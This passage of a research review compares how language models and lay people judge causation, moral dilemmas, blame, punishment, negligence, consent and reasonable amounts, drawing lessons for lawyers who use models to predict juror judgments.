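Some of the mismatches come from the small human samples. If 65% of the public would say yes to a story, the answers of a group of 25 will get it labelled "ambiguous" more than a third of the time, so a second group of people would also disagree with many of the labels. The 98 causal stories on which people leaned clearly one way are a fairer test. For these, Nie and colleagues calculated how often a model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a random "yes" story than to a random "no" story. Guessing would score 0.50. GPT-4 scored 0.61, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored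 highest, at 0.67. On the clear-cut moral stories, GPT-4 scored 0.74.

GPT-4 didn't seem to misread the stories. When the researchers had it explain ten mismatched answers on each task, it got the facts right in all twenty. A much smaller model misstated the facts in eight of its ten causal stories.

Persona prompts had little effect on judgments of causation. Of 25 personas the researchers tried with text-davinci-003, the best matched people on 42.7% of the causal stories and the worst on 37.2%. On the moral stories, where they used an earlier model, the range was much wider, from 18.5% to 37.1%. Giving simulated jurors different personas is therefore unlikely to produce much disagreement about causation, even if it produces some about right and wrong.

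### How much weight each factor gets

Two judges can agree on most stories but for different reasons. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each factor, such as whether someone broke a rule, can reveal this. To calculate it, the researcher averages the answers to all stories that have the factor and subtracts the average for all stories that lack it:

$$\Delta_j = \bar{Y}_{\text{with } j} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without } j}$$

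Suppose people and a model judge whether a man caused an accident in four versions of a story:

| Version | People who say yes | Model's probability of "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He broke a rule by acting | 90% | 90% |
| He broke a rule by failing to act | 58% | 42% |
| He acted but broke no rule | 42% | 58% |
| He failed to act but broke no rule | 10% | 10% |

On MoCa's three-way measure, the model agrees with people on every version (one "yes", two "ambiguous" and one "no"), and the correlation is 0.92. But the model reverses the sizes of the two effects. For people, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of breaking a rule is (90 + 58)/2 − (42 + 10)/2 = 48 percentage points, and the AMCE of acting is (90 + 42)/2 − (58 + 10)/2 = 32 points. For the model, breaking a rule has an AMCE of 32 points and acting has one of 48. A prosecutor who relied on this model would emphasise the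 man's active part in the accident, when the broken rule has more effect on people's judgments.

People are more likely to call an event the cause if it breaks a rule, such as a speed limit, than if it only departs from what usually happens. GPT-4 shared this tendency, but text-davinci-003 had the opposite one, even though it had the second-highest agreement with people on the causal stories. When an event was abnormal, the share of people saying yes rose by about 25 points, and the effect on text-davinci-003 was larger.

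In MoCa's moral stories, people found harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end, but none of the models clearly did. GPT-4 did make this distinction, however, in the stories that Fränken and colleagues generated. Those stories were built to differ only in the factors under study, whereas MoCa's come from many papers and differ in other ways too. If MoCa's side-effect stories also tended to involve less serious harm, for instance, the estimated effect (AMCE) would combine both differences.

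An AMCE can also hide an interaction. If breaking a rule raises causal ratings by 20 points when both events are necessary and lowers them by 20 when either alone is enough, its AMCE across equal numbers of the two kinds of case is zero. Researchers testing the counterfactual account therefore have to compute the effect separately for each kind of case.

### Acts and omissions

People usually see actions as more causal than failures to act, but they sometimes name a failure to act as a cause. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*. Janet, whose job is to oil the machines in a factory, forgets one. Kate, who works in human resources and knows how to oil it, notices but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The answer in their dataset, which builds on human experiments, is that Kate's failure to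 oil the machine caused the breakdown, although oiling it wasn't her job.

Much of the recent research on models and omissions is instead about what someone should do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. In 13 dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), this was true whether or not acting meant breaking the rule.

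In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should she report him?" and to "Should she keep quiet?" People didn't show this tendency. The models had both biases again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. Neither bias appeared in the pretrained version or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning for chat is therefore the likely source of the biases, and it also increased the side-effect effect in the small models that Raimondi and colleagues examined. The comparison also suggests that a model trained on people's answers may be a better starting point for predicting such answers than a chatbot trained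 to give good advice.

The preference for inaction has persisted since then, though it varies widely between models. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it humanely. The friend waits for the driver's instruction in one version and will go ahead unless the driver objects in the other. If a model answers "no" both to having the friend kill the deer and to stopping the friend, its answers consistently favor inaction but not any one outcome for the deer.

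The models did this in 6% to 55% of the pairs. Within each of three model families, the larger model did it less often. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of the pairs, so it was inconsistent in the other direction.

These rates probably overstate the preference for inaction in ordinary cases. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was 30% on those dilemmas but 12% on the ones they left out. Inaction also always meant answering "no", so any general tendency to say "no" would affect the rates. No people answered the dilemmas, so the study can't show whether the models favoured inaction more than people would.

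A model that recommends doing nothing won't necessarily be lenient toward someone who did nothing. In the park stories, neither people nor models clearly judged causing harm more harshly than allowing it. To predict how jurors would judge a lifeguard who failed to help a swimmer, a researcher should therefore ask the model directly about cause and blame. The researcher should use two versions of the story, one where the lifeguard fails to help and one where the lifeguard acts and makes matters worse.

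### Benchmarks of causal judgment

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tests for language models, includes 187 stories from published experiments, 141 about causation and 46 about intention. The answer most people gave to each story counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues gave the stories to six models from 2023 and 2024, which scored 55% to 67% on causation and 73% to 85% on intention. A model may therefore predict lay judgments of intent well but judgments of cause badly.

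The human average of 69.6% measures how often one person agrees with the majority, so the models' overall scores of 62% to 69% are close to it but still short of perfect prediction. If 70% of people said yes to every story, the average person would score 70%, while a model that always predicted the majority would score 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also built a larger benchmark of 1,093 causal stories, mostly by having GPT-4o rewrite existing ones in new settings. Seven models scored between 59% and 65%, and four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 66%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 54%. Six of the models were also tested on the original causal stories, and their scores on the two sets were within four points of each other, so these models probably weren't relying much on memorized wording.

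Two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored 57% and 55%, lower than the others. They improved most when the researchers told them how to reason. The model first lists the events in a story and works out which were necessary or sufficient for the outcome, which broke a norm and which were intentional. Fixed rules then turn these findings into an answer. For instance, when several events were jointly necessary, one of them counts as a cause if it broke a norm or was intentional. With this method, DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 70%, and GPT-4's rose from 64% to 72%, the highest of all.

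The new benchmark favours this method, because the researchers used the same rules to check the answers to the rewritten stories. But the method also improved all six models on the original stories, by 3 to 12 points overall. Someone who needs to predict causal judgments could reasonably try it, as long as they test it on new human answers.

Reasoning may help more when the task is to estimate probabilities. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) asked models and people how likely events were, given information about their causes and effects. The models that had matched people least came closer to human answers when they reasoned step by step, with rank correlations of up to about 0.85.

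However, better reasoning can make a model worse at predicting what people will say when people get the probabilities wrong. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on cases in which two causes can produce the same effect. For example, if a merry-go-round horse breaks, learning that two children were on it should make a rusty bolt a less likely explanation. GPT-4o and Claude made this kind of adjustment and came closest to the correct probabilities, while Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 did not.

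The newest models in Zhang and colleagues' tests date from early 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better at predicting whom people pick as the cause. A researcher can check this by writing a few new stories modelled on the motion detector story and collecting human ratings for all four versions of each. If a model rates the rule-breaker as more of a cause even when one person was enough to cause the outcome, it has the same fault as GPT-4.

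## Bad outcomes, blame and deserved punishment

People who learn that a decision ended badly tend to judge the decision more harshly. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, studied this in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens for them. Either the river stays low, or an unforeseen downpour floods the houses and a worker and his two children die.

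Participants rated how likely a flood had been and whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to expect none. They then rated whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been (negligence), how blameworthy she was and how much punishment she deserved. Among people who read only one ending, the deaths raised ratings of recklessness by 0.33 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), negligence by 0.61, blame by 0.70 and punishment by 1.18.

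### How an outcome affects blame and punishment

Kneer and Skoczeń estimated that almost none of the outcome's effect on blame remained once they took the other ratings into account. People who read about the flood thought Ms. Russel had less reason to expect a dry year, so they considered her more negligent and therefore blamed her more. For punishment, about two thirds of the effect remained. People seem to want more punishment partly because someone died, whatever they think of the risk she took.

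This analysis relies on correlations between answers that the same people gave one after another, so it can't prove that one judgment caused the next. A further experiment changed the perceived risk directly by having an expert witness tell participants that the chance of a flood had been 5%. The effect on negligence fell to 0.28, too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The effects on blame and punishment fell to 0.38 and 0.63. More than half of the participants still put the chance above 5%, so a more prominent statement might have worked better.

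The effects also shrank when people read both endings side by side and compared two farmers who had made the same decision, to 0.26 for negligence, 0.49 for blame and 0.63 for punishment. About 80% of people rated the farmers equally negligent, but only 49% gave them equal punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people don't think luck should affect judgments of negligence, and that people who see only one ending let it do so by mistake. They think people do consider the outcome relevant to punishment, but probably give it too much weight when they see only one ending.

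Nobes and colleagues (2023) also found that outcomes affect blame mainly through perceived negligence, but they ask whether people might be updating their beliefs rationally. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, which averages 12.5%. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should rise to 17% after a flood and fall to about 12% after a dry year, so some difference between the two groups would be reasonable. The side-by-side result doesn't rule this out, because a reader who sees one of two identical farms flood might raise the estimate for both. Whether the updating is rational matters more to a court than to someone predicting a verdict.

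### The same story given to four models

Almeida and colleagues gave this story to their four models from 2023. In the one-ending design, the model estimated the risk in each run before learning what happened. People who also estimated the risk first showed smaller effects (at most 0.83, for punishment) than people who went straight to the ending, so the models should be compared with 0.83 rather than 1.18. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed effects between 1.43 and 5.97 on all six questions. Gemini Pro showed effects only on the two probability questions, but this result was based on only 28 usable answers.

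The table compares Claude 2.1 with people. All figures are Cohen's *d*, and the one-ending figures come from respondents who estimated the risk first.

| Judgment | People, one ending | People, both endings | Claude 2.1, one ending | Claude 2.1, both endings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recklessness | 0.12 | 0.26 or less | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 0.46 | 0.26 | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 0.56 | 0.49 | 4.47 | 6.37 |
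| Punishment | 0.83 | 0.63 | 2.86 | 5.62 |

The models' effects are exaggerated partly because their answers vary less than people's. With one ending, the models' answers had an average standard deviation of 0.88, compared with 1.62 for people. That difference alone would raise an effect of 0.83 to about 1.5, but it can hardly explain Claude 2.1's effect on negligence (*d* = 5.77). If the deaths had moved Claude's ratings by as many points as people's, its answers would need a standard deviation of only about 0.13 to produce that effect.

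The models' errors on recklessness could mislead a lawyer most. A flood can't change what Ms. Russel knew beforehand, and the answers of people who had estimated the risk first hardly varied with the outcome. But three of the models rated her as much more aware of the risk when the workers died. A prosecutor relying on one of those models would expect the deaths to help prove recklessness, even though they mostly make jurors see her as careless.

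Another problem with Llama 2's results is that its risk estimates already differed between the two groups (*d* = 0.60) before it had received either ending. The difference could be due to chance, but only 54 of the 100 runs gave usable answers. If the ending affected which runs were usable, the remaining runs in the two groups weren't comparable.

### What the patterns mean for predicting jurors

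When GPT-4 received both endings in one prompt, the flood still raised its ratings of blame and punishment but no longer had a significant effect on its ratings of negligence, recklessness or probability. The effect on Claude 2.1's negligence ratings shrank but remained far larger than the effect on people's. The effects on Llama 2's ratings grew to between 3.32 and 6.01 on every question except the one about Ms. Russel's reasons. The both-endings design also left out the early risk estimate, so the two designs differ in more than the number of endings.

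A lawyer simulating jurors can easily give a model both endings by accident, for instance by asking about the flood and then typing "What if the river had stayed low?" With GPT-4, the lawyer would probably have concluded after asking both questions that the deaths made no difference to jurors' judgments of negligence. With Claude 2.1, the lawyer would have overestimated the effect of the deaths with or without the follow-up question. With Llama 2, the follow-up question would have increased the overestimate for most judgments.

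The both-endings results are more directly relevant to a defence lawyer who plans to ask jurors to imagine that the river had stayed low. Kneer and Skoczeń tested something similar by describing two possible endings and then saying which one had happened. This reduced the outcome's effect on punishment from 1.22 to 0.44 and on blame from 0.94 to 0.48, and its effect on negligence was no longer significant. A lawyer relying on GPT-4 would have correctly expected the argument to help with negligence. One relying on Claude 2.1 would have expected it to help with negligence but increase the effect of the deaths on blame and punishment, and one relying on Llama 2 would have expected it to mostly backfire.

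The human benchmark also varies between samples and stories. Without a reminder of the other ending, the effect of the flood on blame was 0.70 in one sample and 0.94 in another. In a second story, where a man speeds through an intersection and either hits a car or doesn't, the effect of the crash on blame was 0.52. Its effect on punishment was 1.45, the largest of all. So a model's error on one story is a poor guide to how much to correct its answers on another.

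### Hindsight in newer models

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that current models may have the opposite fault, at least for probabilities. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one session, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate session, it was told that the outcome had happened and asked to ignore this and estimate from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates when told the outcome, whereas hindsight bias would have raised them.

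After allowing for sampling error, the drop was at least 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was at least 0.3 points at one setting and 2.4 at another. Removing the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 points, so part of the result depends on that instruction. The situations come from a public dataset that may have been in the models' training data.

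This test shows that a researcher can't assume a model has too much hindsight bias or too little. The test didn't involve harm, blame or punishment, so it isn't evidence that newer models have stopped exaggerating the effects of a death.

### What people punish for

People's reasons for punishing determine which facts affect a sentence. Someone who punishes because the offender deserves it should care about the harm and the motive, while someone who punishes to deter others should care about how often the police catch such offenders. If they catch one embezzler in ten, a ten-year sentence amounts to an expected year in prison. If they catch half, a two-year sentence poses the same threat.

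Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, used this difference to test what motivates people to punish. In their first study, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and rated from 1 to 7 how severe the punishment should be. Some read about a man who embezzled money, in one version to help his company's underpaid factory workers abroad. Others read about embezzlement to pay for gambling and a lavish life, or about a worse offence, such as dumping toxic waste for profit. The researchers also varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would receive.

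The average rating rose from 4.1 for the less deserving offenders to 5.4 for the more deserving ones, or from several months in jail to slightly more than a year. The deterrence facts raised the average only from 4.09 to 4.17 for the less deserving offenders and from 5.34 to 5.46 for the others. In a later study in the same paper, people said they strongly favoured deterrence but still chose sentences by what the offender deserved. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found a similar mismatch in nationally representative samples, where people supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences.

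The tiny effect of detection is better evidence for desert than the large effect of harm. A supporter of deterrence can also want harsher penalties for more harmful crimes, because they are more important to prevent. But each student read only one case, with no easily detected crime for comparison, and students at one university may not punish as jurors do.

People also seem to pay little attention to whether an offender is likely to reoffend. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but not with the likelihood of future offences. However, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, found that information about a plausible treatment programme affects how much punishment people think an offender deserves. Except for the most serious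 crimes, people were willing to depart from the deserved punishment if they believed something else would prevent reoffending. People may ignore the risk of reoffending unless they are told about a way to reduce it.

Because people's stated motives for punishing differ from their actual ones, anyone using a model has reason to ask it for prison sentences instead of opinions about sentencing. A model could accurately report that the public favours deterrence. But if a researcher put that preference into a persona prompt, the model might give longer sentences for crimes that are hard to detect, which people don't do.

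### Agreement on rankings and disagreement on amounts

Two jurors can rank crimes in the same order of seriousness and still disagree about every sentence. For example, one might give a burglar one year, a robber three and a murderer twelve, while the other would give them five, fifteen and forty.

In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, Robinson and Kurzban report that people across demographic groups and cultures share intuitions about the core of criminal law, which consists of physical aggression, taking things without consent and deception in transactions. In *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, Robinson clarifies that people agree on the relative blame in different cases, not on the specific sentence for each. But he argues that a ranking still leads to specific sentences, because many distinguishable cases have to fit into a limited range of meaningfully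 different punishments.

Setting the range of punishments does not determine the punishment for each crime within it. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein give the example of an armed robber whose crime ranks between burglary, punished by two years, and murder, punished by twelve. Someone who believes in deserved punishment might choose seven years, but the ranking alone would allow anything between two and twelve. Choosing seven also requires agreement on how much worse each crime is. In their studies, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein found fairly strong agreement on the ranking of traditional crimes but weak agreement on the punishments, even for the most common crimes. They also found that people's rankings reflected concerns about prevention as much as deserved punishment.

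Other critics doubt that even the rankings are universal. Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, argue that people judge wrongdoing through largely universal mental processes but that the judgments themselves vary significantly between cultural groups. The two sides are closer than this suggests. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban concede in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* that their earlier wording must not have been careful enough. As Braman and colleagues point out, both sides also accept that people disagree about whether some conduct should be a crime at all.

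A model is therefore more likely to predict rankings of crimes well than amounts of punishment. A researcher should test the ranking on crimes of similar seriousness, and compare the prison terms the model predicts with the number of years people give, including how much their answers vary.

### What tests of models on punishment have found

Few studies seem to have asked models and lay people to punish the same offences. A brief search found none from 2024 to 2026 in which both rated the seriousness of a list of crimes or set damages. The closest comparison it found was *Outraged AI* (2025), which used a fairness game. Someone divides 30 units between two people, and the human or model can punish an unfair division at a personal cost.

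The models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time, for example, o3-mini would punish 92% of the time. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished much more often as soon as the division went from 15:15 to 16:14, and their rate stayed high up to 20:10. The cost of punishing generally affected the models less than it affected people.

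If models treated crimes in the same way, they would punish minor offences too harshly and distinguish too little between minor and serious ones. It is uncertain whether they do, because jurors don't pay for the sentences they impose and the stakes in a game are very different from those of a burglary.

Results from health care suggest that models can also be too lenient. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* found that models and people did not differ significantly on whether patients were responsible for their own harmful behaviour. But the models tended not to say that such a patient was at fault for being deprived of a kidney. Whether a model is too harsh or too lenient may therefore depend on the penalty, and a model that matches people on responsibility may not match them on punishment.

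Agreement with lawyers also doesn't show that a model can predict ordinary people's judgments. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) had three legal experts and three models rate sentencing factors that another model had extracted from 200 cases. All three models' ratings correlated significantly with the experts', and Qwen3-32B agreed with the experts almost as closely as they agreed with one another. The study included no lay people, whose sense of what deserves a longer sentence may differ from a lawyer's.

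The most useful missing test would give current models the flood story with one ending per run, then repeat it with the expert's 5% estimate. A second would vary harm and detection separately, as Carlsmith and colleagues did, to see whether models add years for crimes that are hard to detect. A third, for civil cases, would have models and people set damages for the same injuries. Damages often have no fixed maximum, so people probably disagree more about amounts than about prison terms.

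## Carelessness, consent and the reasonable person

Someone who sues over an accident usually has to show that the person who caused it was negligent, meaning that they took less care than a reasonable person would have. Lawyers often trace this standard to an English case of 1837, *Vaughan v. Menlove*. Menlove ignored repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard. When it caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages, he argued that he had done his best. The court held him liable because a man of ordinary prudence would have been more careful. Courts adjust the standard for children, for professionals such as doctors and for people with physical disabilities, but generally not for people with poor judgment or cognitive disabilities.

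The standard doesn't specify which precautions a reasonable person takes, and *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) describes a long dispute over this. Some scholars think the standard describes what people actually do, so a pedestrian who slips on a banana peel was careless if most people would have seen it. But most people are careless at times, and this view would excuse them all. In a 1932 case about tugboats, Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that failing to take them is inexcusable even if everyone else fails to as well. One way to avoid the problem is to compare the pedestrian with the most careful members of the community. The pedestrian could then be careless even if only a quarter of people would have noticed the peel.

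Other scholars think a precaution is reasonable if it is worth its cost. Hand gave this idea its best-known form in a 1947 case. Under the Hand formula, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a haulier's ordinary trucks carry a 1% chance of a chemical fire that would cost $5 million, and trucks with reinforced sides would prevent it. The expected loss is $50,000. The formula requires the reinforced trucks if they cost an extra $25,000 but not if they cost an extra $75,000. It makes no difference what other hauliers buy.

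A third group thinks the standard is what people ought to do, regardless of what others do or how burdensome it is. Some of them start from Kant's idea that everyone is entitled to equal freedom, and others ask how someone who cared about the victim would have acted. Others hold mixed views. In 2018 Kevin Tobia asked people for the average, ideal or reasonable amount of various things, such as the interest on a loan. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal.

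Judges rarely tell jurors which view to take, since a typical instruction mentions only the ordinary care of a reasonably prudent person.

### Common practice and cost

In Jaeger's first experiment, 99 American adults each decided four negligence cases. In each case, a company had not taken a precaution that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury. Participants read that either 90% or 10% of those in the company's position would have taken the precaution, and that it would have cost either half or one and a half times the expected loss. Jaeger combined each verdict with the participant's confidence in it to get a score from 0 (certain that the company was not negligent) to 21 (certain that it was).

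The average score was 15.3 when 90% of people would have taken the precaution and 10.3 when 10% would have. Participants found negligence 77% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. Cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. To check whether the difference in cost had been too small, Jaeger ran a second experiment with 111 people in which the expected loss was either nine times the cost of the precaution or one ninth of it. Common practice again affected the scores, by 3.0 points, and cost had no effect.

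Only 19 of the 99 participants in the first experiment gave verdicts that followed common practice in all four cases, and 5 gave verdicts that always followed whether the precaution was worth its cost. When few others would have taken the precaution and it wasn't worth its cost, 42% still found the company negligent. Some of them may have thought that a company should pay for any injury it causes.

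Two more experiments varied the share of people who would have avoided the accident from 0% to 90%. Scores rose fairly steadily with the share, with no clear jump at 50% or at any lower point. A researcher testing a model should therefore include several percentages, because a model that treats 50% as a cutoff could match people at 10% and 90% but not in between.

People also differ over who the reasonable person is. For *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg wrote 11 cases, including one about Nadia, who shoots her violent husband while he is attacking her. They asked one group which of each defendant's features a reasonable person in the same situation would share, and the group selected 59% of them. Another group, asked which features a reasonable person would not have, selected only 6%, nearly all of them actions. People seem to start with the defendant, keep whatever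 is normal, and change the unusual things the defendant could control.

Another group rated from 0 to 100 whether jurors should imagine someone who shares a particular trait with the defendant, such as a reasonable woman in Nadia's case. The average rating was 55 for demographic traits and 52 for traits of character or taste, compared with 68 for a generic reasonable person. But many ratings for specific traits were near 0 or 100, so jurors could easily disagree about whom to imagine.

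### Negligence cases rerun on models

Arbel, a law professor, used language models in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) to repeat three published experiments, one each on negligence, consent and contracts. They produced nearly 10,000 simulated decisions from eight models from 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed. Arbel gave each case to a model in a new session, so that it couldn't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. Half of the sessions in the negligence and consent tests included a detailed persona, such as a married 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democratic. These two tests mainly measured whether a change in the case moved the model's ratings in the same direction as people's.

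The negligence test repeated Jaeger's first experiment with seven of the models. The table shows how many points each fact added to the negligence score.

| Respondents | 90% would have taken the precaution, instead of 10% | Precaution was worth its cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| Seven models, with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Seven models, without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |
| Mistral Medium, with personas | 7.42 | 1.69 |

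With personas, common practice mattered more than cost for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel argues that the models must have learned this from how ordinary people talk about carelessness, since legal textbooks emphasise cost. The sizes of the effects suggest the models also learned from the textbooks. Common practice had 4.5 times the effect of cost on people, but only 2.2 times on models with personas and 1.3 times on models without them. A plaintiff's lawyer who relied on these models would correctly emphasise common practice, but might waste time proving that the precaution was cheap.

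Arbel also considers whether people care a little about cost but Jaeger's sample was too small to show it. That is possible, but the models would still overstate the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of cost in Jaeger's first experiment ends at 2.56, well below the models' 4.41. The second experiment, which had a much larger difference in cost, implies an interval from about −1.5 to 1.1. Running the second experiment on the models would be a useful further test, because a model that applies the Hand formula might respond even more strongly to the larger difference.

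The models exaggerated the effect of common practice less than the table suggests. Jaeger's participants each saw four cases, whereas the models were given one per session. A fairer comparison uses only the first case each person saw, where common practice made a 6.0-point difference. By that measure, the models with personas overestimated the effect by about 60% instead of nearly doubling it.

Memorization is unlikely to explain these answers, because a model repeating Jaeger's results would have shown almost no effect of cost. A model could still have recognised the experiment, even in separate sessions, since Jaeger's article prints the full text of the cases.

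### Lies that matter more but undermine consent less

The second test used an experiment by Roseanna Sommers, published in 2020. A customer buys something only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the shop clerk lies about what the item is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but falsely says the purchase will earn points. People rated from 1 to 7 how much the lie mattered to the customer and how far the customer had consented.

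| Judgment | Respondents | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much the lie mattered | People | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered | Eight models, with personas | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Consent | People | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent | Eight models, with personas | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more, yet they thought it undermined the customer's consent less. This is odd if consent is supposed to protect what a person cares about. One explanation is that people think of consent as agreement to the thing itself. The customer who was misled about the points still agreed to buy that item, while the other customer never agreed to buy a camera.

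Seven of the eight models gave higher consent ratings for the lie about the points, and seven rated that lie as mattering more. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception on consent, but its difference in the wrong direction was small and could be due to chance. Arbel calculates that seven or more successes out of eight would happen by luck only 3.5% of the time. That figure assumes the models are independent, but they learned from much of the same text, so the true probability is likely higher.

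The models still underestimated how much consent people see. Their average ratings for the two lies differed by 0.35 on the scale, a third of the difference between people's ratings. For the lie about the points, people's average was above the middle of the scale and the models' was far below it. A shop's lawyer who asked these models whether jurors would think the customer had consented would get a much more pessimistic answer than people gave. Arbel suggests that safety training may have made the models reluctant to call anything consent after a lie, though the experiment can't show this.

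The models could have learned the pattern from legal texts as well as from ordinary conversation, because some legal rules support it. Arbel himself cites one from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which consent is ineffective if someone obtained it by misrepresenting the essential character of the conduct. He nevertheless rules out legal texts as the source, because under legal doctrine a lie about something important usually undermines consent.

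### Fine print

The third test was whether models answer more like ordinary people or like lawyers. In an experiment by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, a customer hears from a salesperson and reads on a flyer that a service has no fees, but the fine print allows a $2.99 charge for each payment. Ordinary people and people with legal training rated how far the customer had consented to the charge, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it.

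All eight models rated enforcement highest, consent second and fairness lowest. Ordinary people and people with legal training both gave the same order, so it can't show which group the models resemble more. In their actual ratings on the three questions combined, five models were closer to ordinary people and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the legally trained group. If each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, at least five of the eight would be closer to ordinary people 36% of the time.

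On average, the models were close to ordinary people on enforcement, about halfway between the two groups on consent, and significantly more likely than ordinary people to call the charge unfair. Personas moved six of the eight models closer to ordinary people, so they are worth trying in a contract case. In the negligence test, however, they improved the estimate for cost but worsened the one for common practice.

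The best model also varied by test. Mistral Medium came closest to people's judgments on negligence, and Grok-4-Fast came closest on consent. Mistral Medium's answers about fine print were more like a lawyer's than a consumer's.

### Reasonable amounts

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked for numbers instead of ratings. They asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the legally reasonable amount of 25 quantities, such as the hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered each question 20 times. About half of the 500 people in the study answered the same questions, and the rest gave the amounts they considered ideal.

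Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' typical answers roughly match people's. They found no significant difference of any kind on reasonable delays to a building project or on how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report the coworker. On 19 of the 25 questions, however, the models' answers tended to be significantly higher or lower than people's, mostly by a moderate amount.

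The models' answers were also more uniform on most questions. Nearly all of them gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give, and at least half put the price of a demonstration permit at exactly $50. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard, which calls for judgment in each case, like a rule with a fixed number. Some places do have such a rule for landlords. California law, for example, presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice, and the models' answers may reflect laws like this one.

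Several of the differences favoured the government or companies. The table shows the median answers.

| Quantity | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
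| Time for which an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues write that no typical model answer is wildly different from the human one, but a model answer of 90 days of detention is nine times the human answer of 10. This may be another case of a model reproducing the law, since a federal statute generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. The models' answers did not consistently favor institutions either. They set lower limits than people's answers did on what cities could charge for a demonstration permit and on how many data breaches technology companies could have.

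For someone predicting a jury, the error matters more than its cause, because a model that has learned the statutory limit will overestimate how long jurors think detention should last, whether or not its answers favour the government. The cause does affect how to fix the error. If the model is repeating the law, telling it to answer as someone without legal training might help, whereas correcting a general bias towards institutions would probably require human data.

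Patel and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of different demographic groups. They treated each group's 25 answers as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern. The models' answers were slightly more similar to those of men than women (0.702 against 0.695), white people than others (0.702 against 0.686), people aged 45 or over than younger people (0.706 against 0.691), and people with a bachelor's degree than those with less education (0.706 against 0.687).

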